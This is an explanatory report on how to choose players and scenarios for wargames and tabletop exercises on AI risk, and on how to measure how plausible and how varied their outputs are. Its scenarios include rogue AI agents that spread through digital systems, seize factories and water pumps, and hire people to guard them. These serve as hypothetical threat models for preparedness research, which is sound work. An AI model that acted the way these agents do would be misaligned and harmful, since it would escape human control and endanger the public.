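# Who takes part and which scenarios are played: designing wargames and red-team exercises on AI risk

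## What these exercises are and how they work

In wargames, tabletop exercises and red-team exercises, people work through a conflict, a crisis or a failure before it happens. Armed forces have used wargames since the nineteenth century. In the past few years, governments, research institutes and AI companies have used all three methods to study how AI systems could cause serious harm and what anyone could do about it. Organisers decide early on who takes part and what situation they face, and these choices probably affect the answers a good deal.

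A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in assigned roles, and those decisions change what happens next. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used much the same definition in its 2023 review of wargaming at the Pentagon. CNA, an American defence research organisation, quotes an older definition in a briefing. It comes from the book *The Art of Wargaming* and adds that no actual forces move, which excludes field manoeuvres. A wargame produces a chain of moves and counter-moves, together with whatever the players noticed. The U.S. Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) lists "ideas, issues, and insights" as the product, and notes that the game often can't go on until players make decisions nobody anticipated. After one wargame that Breaking Defense (2026) covered, General Eubank told reporters that he had written down 19 things and that none of them was a product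 to buy. He thought the biggest lesson for US Army Cyber Command was that it had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions by themselves.

In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a scenario, an unfolding situation that the organisers describe. They usually play assigned roles. A facilitator guides the discussion and introduces new events, which need not depend on what the group decides. The exercise produces proposed responses and, often more usefully, a record of what participants found they lacked, such as information, legal powers or a plan. Some organisers use tabletop exercises to inform other work. AI 2027, a narrative scenario about rapid progress in AI, drew on about 25 of them and on comments from more than 100 people.

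A red team is a group of people (or, increasingly, AI models) that looks for ways a system or plan can fail or be misused. It reports the failures and methods of attack it finds, ideally in enough detail for someone to reproduce them and fix the fault. The name comes from gaming. A former player of crisis games in the early 1960s told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the red team played the Soviet side. Today, people who red-team an AI model mostly test the model itself by typing requests and examining the responses, whereas wargame players work through a story.

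People in the field use these names loosely. RAND, an American research institute, uses "game", "exercise" and "simulation" for the same event. In this report, an "option" is one distinct thing that any of these exercises produces, whether a risk, a failure, a way of attacking or a response.

The AI exercises descend from the political games of the 1950s, in which players stood in for governments during an invented crisis. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) describes five years of these games at RAND. In *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) credited RAND with pioneering the realistic kind, though he knew of earlier German and Japanese games that mixed politics with war. He reported that RAND's experimenters had tried to quantify political and economic factors but gave up early because the numbers oversimplified the world.

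### A Day After exercise from start to finish

RAND's current series on AI is called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI system that could do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. "Day After" is an older RAND method for crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in detail for a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

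A RAND exercise brings together ten to sixteen people for two hours and requires no preparation from them. RAND picks participants for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, and chooses a date when it is confident that at least ten people from different professional backgrounds can attend. In the Robot Insurgency runs, each player played a member of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US President on security. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. The role-play is light. For example, the player representing the Treasury speaks for its interests but may depart from them, and need not imitate any real Treasury Secretary.

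The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that technology, politics and the weaknesses of computer systems are roughly the same as today, except where the scenario specifies a change. This prevents them from resolving the crisis with technology that does not exist, but it also excludes futures that differ from the present in ways the designers did not specify.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on the crisis and takes questions. The players of Robot Insurgency learn that a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there are reports of similar attacks around the world, and the government cannot establish who is responsible. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the attack means for national security, what the government should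 try to achieve and what each response might set off. The players have a set of possible courses of action, which RAND's designers wrote and the game presents as the work of the players' fictional staffs. They finish by recommending a course of action to the President.

The second turn takes place a week later in game time, and the crisis usually gets worse or develops unexpectedly. The expert briefs the committee again. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking over factories, with no known motive. The committee has to advise the President again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first-turn advice with hindsight. In some runs they also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent or soften it.

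By the definitions above, this is more a tabletop exercise than a wargame. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the committee's first recommendation does not change the news a week later. This lets analysts compare how different groups respond to nearly the same events, though RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. However, nobody finds out how China, or the agents, would have reacted to the advice.

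A notetaker records three kinds of thing throughout the two hours. "Key issues" are the judgments that the players' recommendations depended on, such as who was behind the attack. "Capabilities" are tools or powers that the players wished the government had. "Playbooks" are plans they wished someone had already written. The notetaker also records needs that the discussion implied but nobody stated, so part of the final list is the analysts' interpretation. RAND staff who watched the sessions compare notes across the runs and publish an after-action report. The report on Robot Insurgency, which was run four times, contained seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, among them a back channel to Beijing for talking about a rogue AI agent.

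Smith and colleagues kept the exercise to two hours so that it could be repeated with many different audiences. They reasoned that, because so little is known about AGI, people with different experience would together identify more of the issues and plans that matter. That assumption is sensible, but the four runs do not test it. The short format also respects a practical limit stressed in an older RAND note on free-form games. Such games depend on their players' knowledge and experience, so designers should pick issues that interest those players and use their time well.

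RAND has repeated the format many times. By October 2025, according to Girven of RAND, the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios and collected more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players in each two-hour run. A later web page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of simulations in the "hundreds". Public reports cover only twenty runs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which shares its main title with the other after-action reports, covers six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have reached it. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. The other four are the Robot Insurgency runs.

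The method has also been used in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions there, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played Cabinet members over two turns. Another long series, besides RAND's, is Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 of its games over four years. Their evidence is the experience of the facilitators, and much of the literature on these exercises rests on similar evidence.

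### Why the people and the scenario matter

The best-known argument for playing such games comes from "The Role of War Games and Exercises", a 1987 chapter by Thomas Schelling, an economist who won the Nobel prize in 2005. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes from it at length. Schelling grants that games hold people's attention, and that players can try out a policy they would not yet propose in earnest or mock their own government from behind a role. But none of this, he wrote, shows that a game can produce an insight that ordinary analysis could not. To show that, he offered what he called an impossibility theorem, which says that however rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

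However long an analyst works alone, they can list only the possibilities they can imagine themselves. Someone with different knowledge and aims can make a move the analyst would not have thought of, and the analyst then has to respond to it.

If that is right, an exercise yields more when its players think of different things. Six people with the same training who read the same reports will share most of their blind spots, and a seventh from the same office adds little. Scenarios matter for a similar reason. People mostly think about the problem in front of them, and a new event forces them to consider something that none of them would have raised. But the theorem also applies to the people who write scenarios, so the second turn of a Day After exercise can only include surprises that somebody at RAND thought of.

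Schelling claimed more than his theorem supports. It shows that one person's list has gaps, but not that a game will fill them or that what fills them will be any good. He said games produce insights that "analysis, reflection, and discussion" cannot, but a discussion also brings in other people's ideas, and so does writing to ten strangers to ask for them. A game plausibly adds pressure, because a player cannot politely acknowledge an awkward move and then carry on as before. Bloomfield reported that senior scholars had "eye-opening perceptions" about their own specialties that only the game brought out. This is encouraging, but the testimony comes from people who liked gaming, and he had no comparison group.

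The wrong mix of players can also narrow the range of outcomes a game explores. In the early-1960s games that the former player described to WGBH, a control team fed both sides misinformation and other "mischief" to provoke them into aggressive moves, but this rarely worked. The player thought this was because senior American officials would not do, even in a game, what they would consider reckless in life, and expected the Soviets to behave the same way. The player hoped this meant that real wars are hard to escalate, but it could equally mean that cautious Americans played the Soviets unrealistically. Bloomfield had warned in 1959 that "culture-bound Americans" might not react as foreign governments would, however hard they tried to act the part.

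In the mid-1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians' version went nuclear several times and the social scientists' version never did. The paper attributes the difference to the realism of the social scientists' game, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That may be right, but the games differed in both design and players, so we cannot tell from this episode which was responsible.

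### Plausibility and variety

An exercise that brings in new people and strange events will produce more unusual options, some of them nonsense, so judging its output requires measuring both plausibility and variety. Plausibility is the degree to which an option could happen, or someone could carry it out, given the constraints of the world. Variety is the number of different kinds of option the exercise produces, not the total number of options.

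Suppose AI agents have seized the controls of a city's water pumps, and two groups each propose four ways to keep the water running. The first group, all control engineers, would run the pumps by hand, cut off remote access, restore the controllers from backup or install spare ones. All four could work, but they all depend on the same pumps, so if the pumps have burned out, the city has no plan. The second group, from a mix of professions, would truck in water from neighbouring towns, persuade the agents to give the pumps back, pass a worldwide ban on such agents within days or move the whole population to the coast. These four approaches are very different from one another, and three are fanciful, but the trucks are a sound idea that the engineers missed. Anyone who scored the two lists on plausibility alone would have rejected the second list, including the trucks.

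An event or action can be plausible without being probable. A city could bring in water by truck, whether or not any mayor is likely to order it. An exercise about rare disasters would have little to discuss if it left out everything unlikely.

RAND's political games of the 1950s assigned judging moves and introducing events to separate teams, neither of which played. As Bloomfield describes it, players submitted their moves in writing, and a team of umpires ruled on whether each was plausible before it took effect. A second team, called "nature", introduced new facts and started crises in other parts of the world when the game slowed. In a modern tabletop exercise, the scenario's writers and the facilitator usually do both jobs, with much less time for either.

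Even in a careful report, the length of a list is a poor guide to how varied its entries are. The Robot Insurgency list has nineteen numbered entries, but shutting down selected machines or infrastructure appears three times, under key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Anyone counting the kinds of option those four runs produced has to decide first whether to count that as one option or three.

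## Measuring the plausibility and variety of options

To compare two exercises, an analyst has to turn each notetaker's record into numbers in the same way. The analyst usually merges duplicate options, asks independent raters to score the remaining options, checks that the raters agree, and counts the kinds of option. Most of these methods come from research on brainstorming and product design, where people have long argued about what makes one list of ideas better than another.

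### Merging duplicates

Two players often propose the same thing in different words, so the number of options depends on how readily the analyst merges similar proposals. Sorensen, Ashworth and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity*, reviewed work on scoring design ideas and found that everyone who measured quantity had counted the ideas listed without merging near-copies.

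Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, show how much the number of distinct ideas depends on the rule for merging duplicates. Their students submitted 1,368 ideas for products and businesses, in five sets. Raters read lists of about 80 ideas, grouped the similar ones and marked any that were "identical or essentially identical". Kornish and Ulrich then merged two ideas if enough of the raters who had seen both had marked them as identical. In the set about classroom technology, 311 ideas shrank to 271 when they required 70% of raters to agree, and to 216 when they required only half.

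The analyst should fix the threshold before seeing the lists and apply it to every team, because neither figure is the true one. Matches can also form chains that link unlike ideas. In another set, a chain of supposedly identical pairs connected a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. Kornish and Ulrich therefore merged a group of ideas only when every idea in it matched every other.

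Which entries to merge also depends on the purpose. An analyst measuring variety should count the three shutdown entries in RAND's Robot Insurgency list as one option, because they all concern the same way of stopping the agents. Someone planning what to do next should keep them separate, because deciding when to shut things down, building a tool to do it and writing a plan are different jobs.

### Rating what remains

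In *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas* (2006), Dean, Hender and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and found that researchers used the same words for different things. Some called an idea creative if it was new, and others only if it would also work. They proposed scoring four qualities separately: novelty, workability, relevance to the problem and specificity. Each quality has two parts, and each part has a scale with a clearly different description for each point, so raters can pick the description that fits instead of deciding what "3 out of 5" means. Agreement between raters was high, even when different raters applied the scales to different problems.

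Workability is the nearest of the four to plausibility. Kuzmickaja, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *In Need of Creative Mobile Service Ideas?*, who used Dean's framework, call an idea workable if someone can easily implement it and it breaks no known constraint. For exercises on AI risk the word "easily" has to go, since governments do very difficult things in emergencies. For the city whose water pumps AI agents have seized, a plausibility scale could look like this:

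| Score | What the option would need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Only people, tools and powers already in place | Trained staff run the pumps by hand |
| 3 | Something that exists elsewhere and could arrive in time | Trucks bring water from neighbouring towns |
| 2 | Something nobody has shown to work | Negotiators persuade the agents to give the pumps back |
| 1 | Something impossible in the time available | Every country bans such agents within days |

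The same scale works for risks if the rater asks what an attacker, or a failing system, would need.

Raters should score plausibility separately from probability, as *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* did in its 2026 rubric for AI risks. They should also score it separately from how much good an option would do. Chan and Schunn, in *The Importance of Separating Appropriateness into Impact and Feasibility*, argue that creativity researchers often fail to separate these two. For example, the city can certainly send for water trucks, but they may carry only enough water for drinking.

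Novelty is how unusual a single option is, whereas variety describes the whole set. Raters can judge novelty only against ideas they already know, so an option may seem original to a soldier but familiar to an epidemiologist. An analyst can instead count how many teams came up with the option, which is easier to check but depends on who was on the teams.

Raters need to score options for both novelty and plausibility, because a high novelty score is a poor guide to plausibility. *InnoEval* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating research ideas, reports a slight negative correlation between novelty and feasibility. Kuzmickaja and colleagues, however, compared 400 ideas for mobile phone services from Finnish children aged 7 to 12 with 400 from adults, and found that the children's ideas were both more original and more workable.

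Research on creativity also offers useful methods for running the rating. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), 1,002 people recruited online rated 2,800 product ideas, with about ten raters per idea. They saw the ideas in random order, along with a few attention checks. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) told raters to judge each idea by itself and to ignore its length, grammar and style. Exercises on AI can copy all of this except the use of a large group of non-experts, because most people don't know whether a water utility can run without its controllers. An organiser will usually have to rely on a handful of raters who know the field.

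With so few raters, one strict person can change the result. In an experiment reported in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity* (2025), some participants scored ideas generously and others harshly, and they disagreed especially about workability. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each rater's bias and adjust for it.

Raw agreement between raters can also mislead, because some of it occurs by chance. Suppose two raters sort 20 options into plausible and implausible, each calls 16 of them plausible, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68),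 or about 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters both accept 14 options, but they both reject only 2 and disagree about the other 4, so they have hardly settled what "implausible" means.

### Raters and the unprecedented

A panel can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong, because people tend to judge what could happen by what they have seen happen. Suppose a team suggests that the agents might hire people online to guard the pumps. A water engineer may give this a 1 because no attacker on a water system has ever done it. A fraud investigator would probably score it higher, knowing that criminals recruit strangers online who never learn whom they are working for. If all the raters are engineers, their scores will agree closely and nobody will notice the mistake. Adjusting for strict and lenient raters cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

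There is some indirect evidence for such a bias. Kornish and Ulrich found that ideas similar to many others got higher ratings than ideas similar to few. The raters were the students who had produced the ideas, though nobody rated their own. Perhaps good ideas occur to many people, or perhaps the students preferred ideas similar to their own. We cannot tell which from the ratings. *Evaluating Creativity* (Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2022) reports that a rater's personality and the context of an idea affect how the rater weighs novelty and usefulness. None of these studies involved crisis exercises, so we can only guess at the size of the bias there. Raters can also err in the other direction, because a vivid story can make an event seem more probable.

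An exercise's sponsor is an especially bad choice of rater. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the conclusions of a working group of experienced American military wargamers, who advised against letting a game's sponsor judge the moves or play Blue, the sponsor's own side. The group also wanted an independent board to review everything from the assumptions to the analysis. Yet its working definition of a valid wargame, which it called necessary but insufficient, includes the sponsor accepting the game as valid. The sponsor's acceptance is a poor test of an unprecedented option, because sponsors have most reason to reject an option that would wreck their plan.

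A few simple rules would reduce the bias. Raters who give a low score should have to name the constraint the option would break, and "it has never happened" should not count as one. The panel should include people from several professions, including at least one not represented among the players. The analyst should report the spread of scores as well as the average. If one well-informed rater gives an option a 4 and the others give it a 1, someone should ask that rater why before anyone deletes the option.

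### The effective number of categories

After removing duplicates, the analyst sorts the options into categories. Downes-Martin's working group sorted its own proposals by "silent clustering", in which people group the items without talking and then discuss what each group means. This prevents the most confident speaker from settling the categories at the start.

Counting the categories is a start, but a team that put nearly everything into one category has explored less than a team that spread its options evenly. The effective number of categories takes this into account. If p is the share of a team's options that falls in a given category, the formula is

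H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the categories and ln is the natural logarithm. H is the Shannon entropy, which is higher the more evenly the options are spread. Taking exp(H) turns it back into a number of categories, namely how many equally full categories would give the same spread.

Suppose a team produces 20 options, four in each of five categories. Each category's share p is 0.2, so H = ln 5, or about 1.61, and exp(H) is exactly 5. A second team splits its 20 options 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1 across five categories. The large category contributes −0.8 × ln 0.8, or 0.18, to H, and each small one contributes −0.05 × ln 0.05, or 0.15. H comes to 0.78 and exp(H) to about 2.2, so the second team's options are about as varied as if they were split equally between two categories.

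The result depends heavily on how duplicates are merged. If the 16 options in the big category are really 4 options that players restated, the split becomes 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective number rises from 2.2 to 4.

The effective number can fall when a team adds options. A team with one option in each of five categories scores 5. If it then adds 15 more distinct options, all in the first category, its score drops to 2.2. Sorensen and colleagues would count this as a defect, because they argue that a new, distinct idea should always raise a set's variety and that nobody should be able to improve a score by deleting ideas. A widely used variety score that Shah and colleagues proposed in 2003 also breaks these rules, because it divides by the number of ideas. In an example from Sorensen and colleagues, removing one of eleven ideas raises that score from about 6.5 to 7.1. The effective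 number is still useful for showing that a team got stuck on one theme, but the analyst should print it next to the plain count of options and of categories.

Anyone measuring variety also has to decide how broad each category is. Sorensen and colleagues arrange ideas in a tree, with general principles at the top, then concrete devices, then details. For clearing a car windscreen, "melt the ice" and "remove the ice" are different principles, an ice scraper is one device for removing it, and a scraper with a mitten attached is a detail. The water-pump engineers' proposals include four devices but only one principle. For emergency planning, variety in principles matters more, because options that share a principle tend to fail together.

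A single figure can then combine variety and plausibility: the number of categories that contain at least one option scoring 3 or more. The engineers score 1, and so does the mixed group, because among its options only trucks reach 3. Together the two groups score 2.

### Estimating what both teams missed

A count of categories includes only options the players thought of. If two teams work separately on the same scenario, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many options both missed. The method comes from estimating animal populations. Kornish and Ulrich use the example of fishing in a lake. If you throw back each fish and keep catching the same ones, the lake probably doesn't hold many.

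Suppose team A lists 12 options, team B lists 15, and 6 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's options. If it also found about half of all the options there are, its 15 options imply a total of about 30. In general, the estimate is the first team's count times the second team's count, divided by the number they share: 12 × 15 / 6 = 30. Together the teams found 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different options, so about 9 remain unseen. If they shared 10 options instead, the estimate would drop to 18 and the teams would have found 17, leaving about 1 unseen.

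| Options on both lists | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| 6 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 7 | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 18 | 17 | 1 |

The first three rows differ only in how many pairs of options the analyst treated as the same. Two such decisions change the estimated number of unseen options from 14 to 6, so the estimate is only a rough guide. Kornish and Ulrich had far more data and still got wide ranges. They applied a related formula, for a single pool of ideas, to one set of 290 product ideas and estimated that about 2,100 distinct ideas existed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1,300 to 3,300.

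The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every option is equally easy to find. Teams with the same background violate the second assumption, which can make the method underestimate how many options remain unseen. Suppose there are 30 options, but engineers would think of only 18 of them. If two teams of engineers list 12 and 15 options from those 18, they will share 12 × 15 / 18 = 10 on average. The formula then gives a total of 18 with 1 unseen, when 13 are in fact unseen. Its estimate is correct only for the options engineers would think of. If both teams could draw on all 30 options, they would share only about 6, and the formula would give a total of about 30 with 9 unseen.

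Kornish and Ulrich estimate only the ideas that an unlimited number of *comparable* people would produce. They point out that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would give very different ideas for surgical instruments. A large overlap between similar teams therefore shows only that more people of the same kind would add little. When the teams differ, the estimate can be too high. If an organiser compares a team of engineers with a team of lawyers and they share only 2 options, the formula gives a total of 90, mostly because the two professions think about different things.

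### Counting teams instead of people

An organiser who runs ten sessions with twelve people in each has a sample size of ten, not 120, because the people in each session hear one another's ideas and write one list together. If somebody mentions water trucks in the first five minutes, all twelve spend the next hour thinking about trucks.

This makes comparisons expensive. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether mixed teams produce more options than teams from a single profession, and would care about a difference of 5. Teams of the same type also differ from one another, say with a standard deviation of 6 options. The organiser accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of teams needed in each condition is approximately

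n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / 5²

which comes to 22.6, or about 23 teams. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The whole experiment takes 46 teams, or about 550 people at twelve to a team.

Smaller differences take many more teams to detect. A difference of 10 options would take about 6 teams per condition, and a difference of 2.5 would take about 90. The standard deviation of 6 is an assumption, so an organiser would need a few trial runs to estimate it.

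Few exercises on AI come near these numbers. If five of RAND's ten pandemic runs had used mixed teams and five had not, then by the same formula RAND could reliably have detected only a difference of about 11 options or more, and correcting for the small number of teams would raise that threshold. RAND did not set out to make this comparison, but anyone who sees that one of its sessions was livelier than another and attributes the difference to who took part has much less evidence than the number of participants suggests.

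### What a fair comparison needs

Even with enough teams, a comparison is unreliable if the teams differ in ways other than the one being tested. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) describes one of the few crisis games built as an experiment. Its International Crisis Wargame tests whether weaknesses in the computer systems that control nuclear weapons make leaders more likely to use those weapons. Players form the cabinet of "Our State", which is in a dispute with "Other State" over a border region. Some groups learn that their own nuclear control system has a weakness, some that they can break into the enemy's, some both and some neither. Everything else is the same for all groups. The facilitator reads from a script and may not add anything.

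To compare different groups of participants, organisers should give every team the same scenario, briefing and amount of time. Otherwise, differences in the results could come from the setup rather than from who took part. Organisers have almost never repeated discussion-style wargames with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions, so records of past games are of little help in this comparison.

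Organisers should assign players to teams at random. Schechter and colleagues assigned players to groups at random, and the groups to conditions. An organiser can't assign professions at random, but can recruit equal numbers of, say, engineers, lawyers, diplomats and doctors, and draw lots to decide who joins a mixed team and who joins a team from their own profession. Both conditions then contain the same kinds of people, and only the mixing differs. If the organiser compares a mixed team of volunteers with the usual office staff, the volunteers may do better because they wanted to take part.

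The raters should not know which condition an option came from. Hiding the team's name is not enough, because jargon reveals a team's profession. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* rephrased all the ideas before raters saw them. An organiser could do the same, ideally through someone who does not know the conditions either. The study was also registered publicly in advance, which makes it harder to switch to a more flattering measure afterwards.

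Finally, the organiser has to repeat the exercise and keep each run's list of options separate, because the overlap between runs can't be calculated from a report that combines them. Wargame organisers don't routinely do this. According to lecture slides published by ISODARCO (2024), an international school on disarmament, the field's problems include organisers often collecting data only incidentally, keeping it closed and treating their designs as intellectual property.

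All this control makes the game less realistic. To keep their game repeatable, Schechter and colleagues used invented countries with equal forces, and no live opponent. Players face a mild version of the crisis and then a severe one, but what they do in the first has no effect on the second. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the game less absorbing than a more complex one, though surveys after play suggested that players cared about the outcome. The simple design let them run the game over a hundred times in a dozen places, with more than 500 players in groups of four to six. So 46 teams is achievable if the teams are small and the game is short.

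Schechter and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a designer can give up some control for more realism, or the reverse. They think experiments suit questions about why something happens, while ordinary games are better for exploring the range of possibilities. So an organiser who wants options for a real crisis should probably run the richest game available. But testing whether mixed teams produce more varied options requires an experiment, because that is a question about cause and effect, even though the outcome measured is a range of possibilities.

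The printed checklist of actions in the International Crisis Wargame would not suit that experiment. Each group also describes its plan in its own words, but the main data are the actions it marks on the list. The list makes a hundred runs easy to compare, but it is unlikely to include an action that no player had taken before, because the designers based it on common actions in earlier games. A study of variety could keep the script and the random assignment, but it would have to let teams write down their own options, which would take extra work to merge and rate.

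## Choosing the players of a wargame or tabletop exercise

An organiser has to decide which occupations to draw players from, how senior the players should be, how much their beliefs about AI should differ, how mixed the group should be in age, sex and nationality, and whether people should play their own jobs. Hardly anyone has tested these choices in exercises on AI, but decades of research on whether mixed teams do better work in ordinary organisations give a rough idea of what to expect.

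### Job-related and demographic diversity

Studies of work teams usually separate job-related diversity (differences in occupation, function or training) from demographic diversity (differences in age, sex, ethnicity and so on). Several meta-analyses pool studies that correlate team diversity with performance. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) covers the quality of teams' work. *Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, 2009) covers innovation. *Defying Conventional Wisdom* (van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg, 2012) covers performance in general, and innovation separately.

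| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Correlation with job-related diversity | Correlation with demographic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and Horwitz | Quality of work | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Hülsheger and colleagues | Innovation | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | All performance | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | Innovation | 0.09 | 0.02 |

These correlations are small. If you picked two teams at random, the one with the more varied jobs would do better about 54% of the time at a correlation of 0.13, and about 52% of the time at 0.05. The two figures from Hülsheger and colleagues are also imprecise enough that the range around each includes zero.

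Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, pooled far more evidence. They searched in 13 languages and found 615 reports with 2,638 effect sizes. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity (differences in personality or education level, for example) all correlated positively with performance on average, but each average correlation was below 0.1. The correlations were more positive when the task was complex or called for creativity, as a crisis exercise does. Wallrich and colleagues still doubt that the promise of better performance is the best argument for diversity.

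*The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (Joshi and Roh, 2009) combined data on 8,757 teams and found that diversity had very small direct effects on team performance, which doubled or tripled after accounting for industry, occupation and type of team. Of the job-related differences, function, the kind of work people do, had the clearest link to performance, at 0.13. An organiser who can vary only one thing about the players should probably vary the kind of work they do.

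Some of the apparent harm from demographic diversity may come from the people scoring the teams. Van Dijk and colleagues found a significant negative link between diversity and performance when people rated the performance, but not when it was measured objectively, though they had less data on objective measures. This is another reason to hide a team's make-up from the people who rate its options.

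These meta-analyses also measure how well teams did, not how many kinds of option they thought of. Friction between members hurts a workplace team's work every day for months, whereas a crisis exercise lasts only an afternoon, and a single useful remark from an unusual player can justify inviting them. Varied players could therefore benefit an exercise more than these correlations suggest, but nobody has shown that they do.

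In *The scientific case for diversity in nuclear weapons policymaking*, Reitmann argues more specifically for demographic diversity. Reitmann says the American officials who control nuclear strategy are mostly white men who keep reproducing the same theories of deterrence. The evidence includes eight interviews and published accounts by insiders. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, recalled that "you had to master the technical details before you could have an opinion". Some women found that colleagues thought they weren't serious because they had worked on arms control.

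Both examples describe a group that selects people for their outlook. Adding women or people of colour selected for the same outlook might change little, and Reitmann accepts that a closed working culture can cancel the benefits of a mixed team. The better lesson for an exercise is to recruit outside the usual circle, which will often also change the demographic mix. Sometimes a personal characteristic also brings knowledge that the scenario needs. For example, a wheelchair user living on the tenth floor knows things about a water shortage that a planner may not.

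### Whether diverse groups beat able ones

People who want mixed groups often cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they imagine a problem with a fixed set of solutions, each with a value, and a single best one. Each problem solver starts from some solution, moves to a better one whenever their method finds one, and eventually gets stuck. In a group, when one member gets stuck, the next continues from there, until nobody can improve the result.

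This small example has four solutions, worth 10, 40, 70 and 100. The table shows where each solver or pair ends up from each starting point.

| Starting value | Ann | Ben | Two people like Ann | Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| 70 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 77.5 | 70 | 77.5 | 100 |

Ann is a better solver than Ben on average, but she gets stuck at 70. A second Ann adds nothing because she gets stuck there too, while Ben can get from 70 to 100.

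Hong and Page's three main assumptions are that no solver always reaches the best solution alone, that every other solution can be improved by somebody in the population, and that one type of solver is best on average. They prove that if you draw a large enough pool of solvers, a random group from it will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the pool's top performers. In a huge pool, the top performers are all copies of the same best solver, so they get stuck in the same places. A big random group contains every type, so someone can always improve the solution until the group reaches the best one.

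Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this result is close to trivial because the assumptions already contain the conclusion. The "able" group consists of clones, while the random group includes, for every obstacle, someone who can overcome it. She also thought that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the benefits of randomness, which programmers have long used to improve searches, rather than diversity. Grim, Singer and colleagues later varied the simulated problem in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) and found that the result depends on how random the problem is. When good solutions resemble one another, so that skill carries over from one part of the problem to the next, the top performers can outperform the random group.

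Thompson is right that the theorem can't show that a mixed panel will beat a panel of experts in practice. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see one and passes it on, whereas real groups often fail to share what only one member knows. The point about Ann and Ben still holds, since it hardly depends on the theorem. Someone who gets stuck in different places from the rest of the group is worth including, provided they know enough to improve on what the others propose.

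### A test with police officers and a burning icebreaker

Badu, Andreassen and colleagues (2025), in *From Gaps to Gains*, compared two groups in a tabletop exercise, one made up entirely of police officers and the other of people from the police, fire service, health service, defence and civil service. Thirty-seven people took part in six groups, but the comparison covers only these two. In the scenario, a nuclear-powered icebreaker was on fire off northern Norway with 120 crew on board, two of them badly injured. Five hours later, its reactor lost coolant and began to release radioactive material.

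Between the two stages, everyone answered twelve multiple-choice questions that tested whether they remembered the facts, understood them and could predict what would happen next. The mixed group averaged 58.2% and the police group 53.2%, a gap of less than one question per person. Badu and colleagues report no significance test, and they were in effect comparing only two teams.

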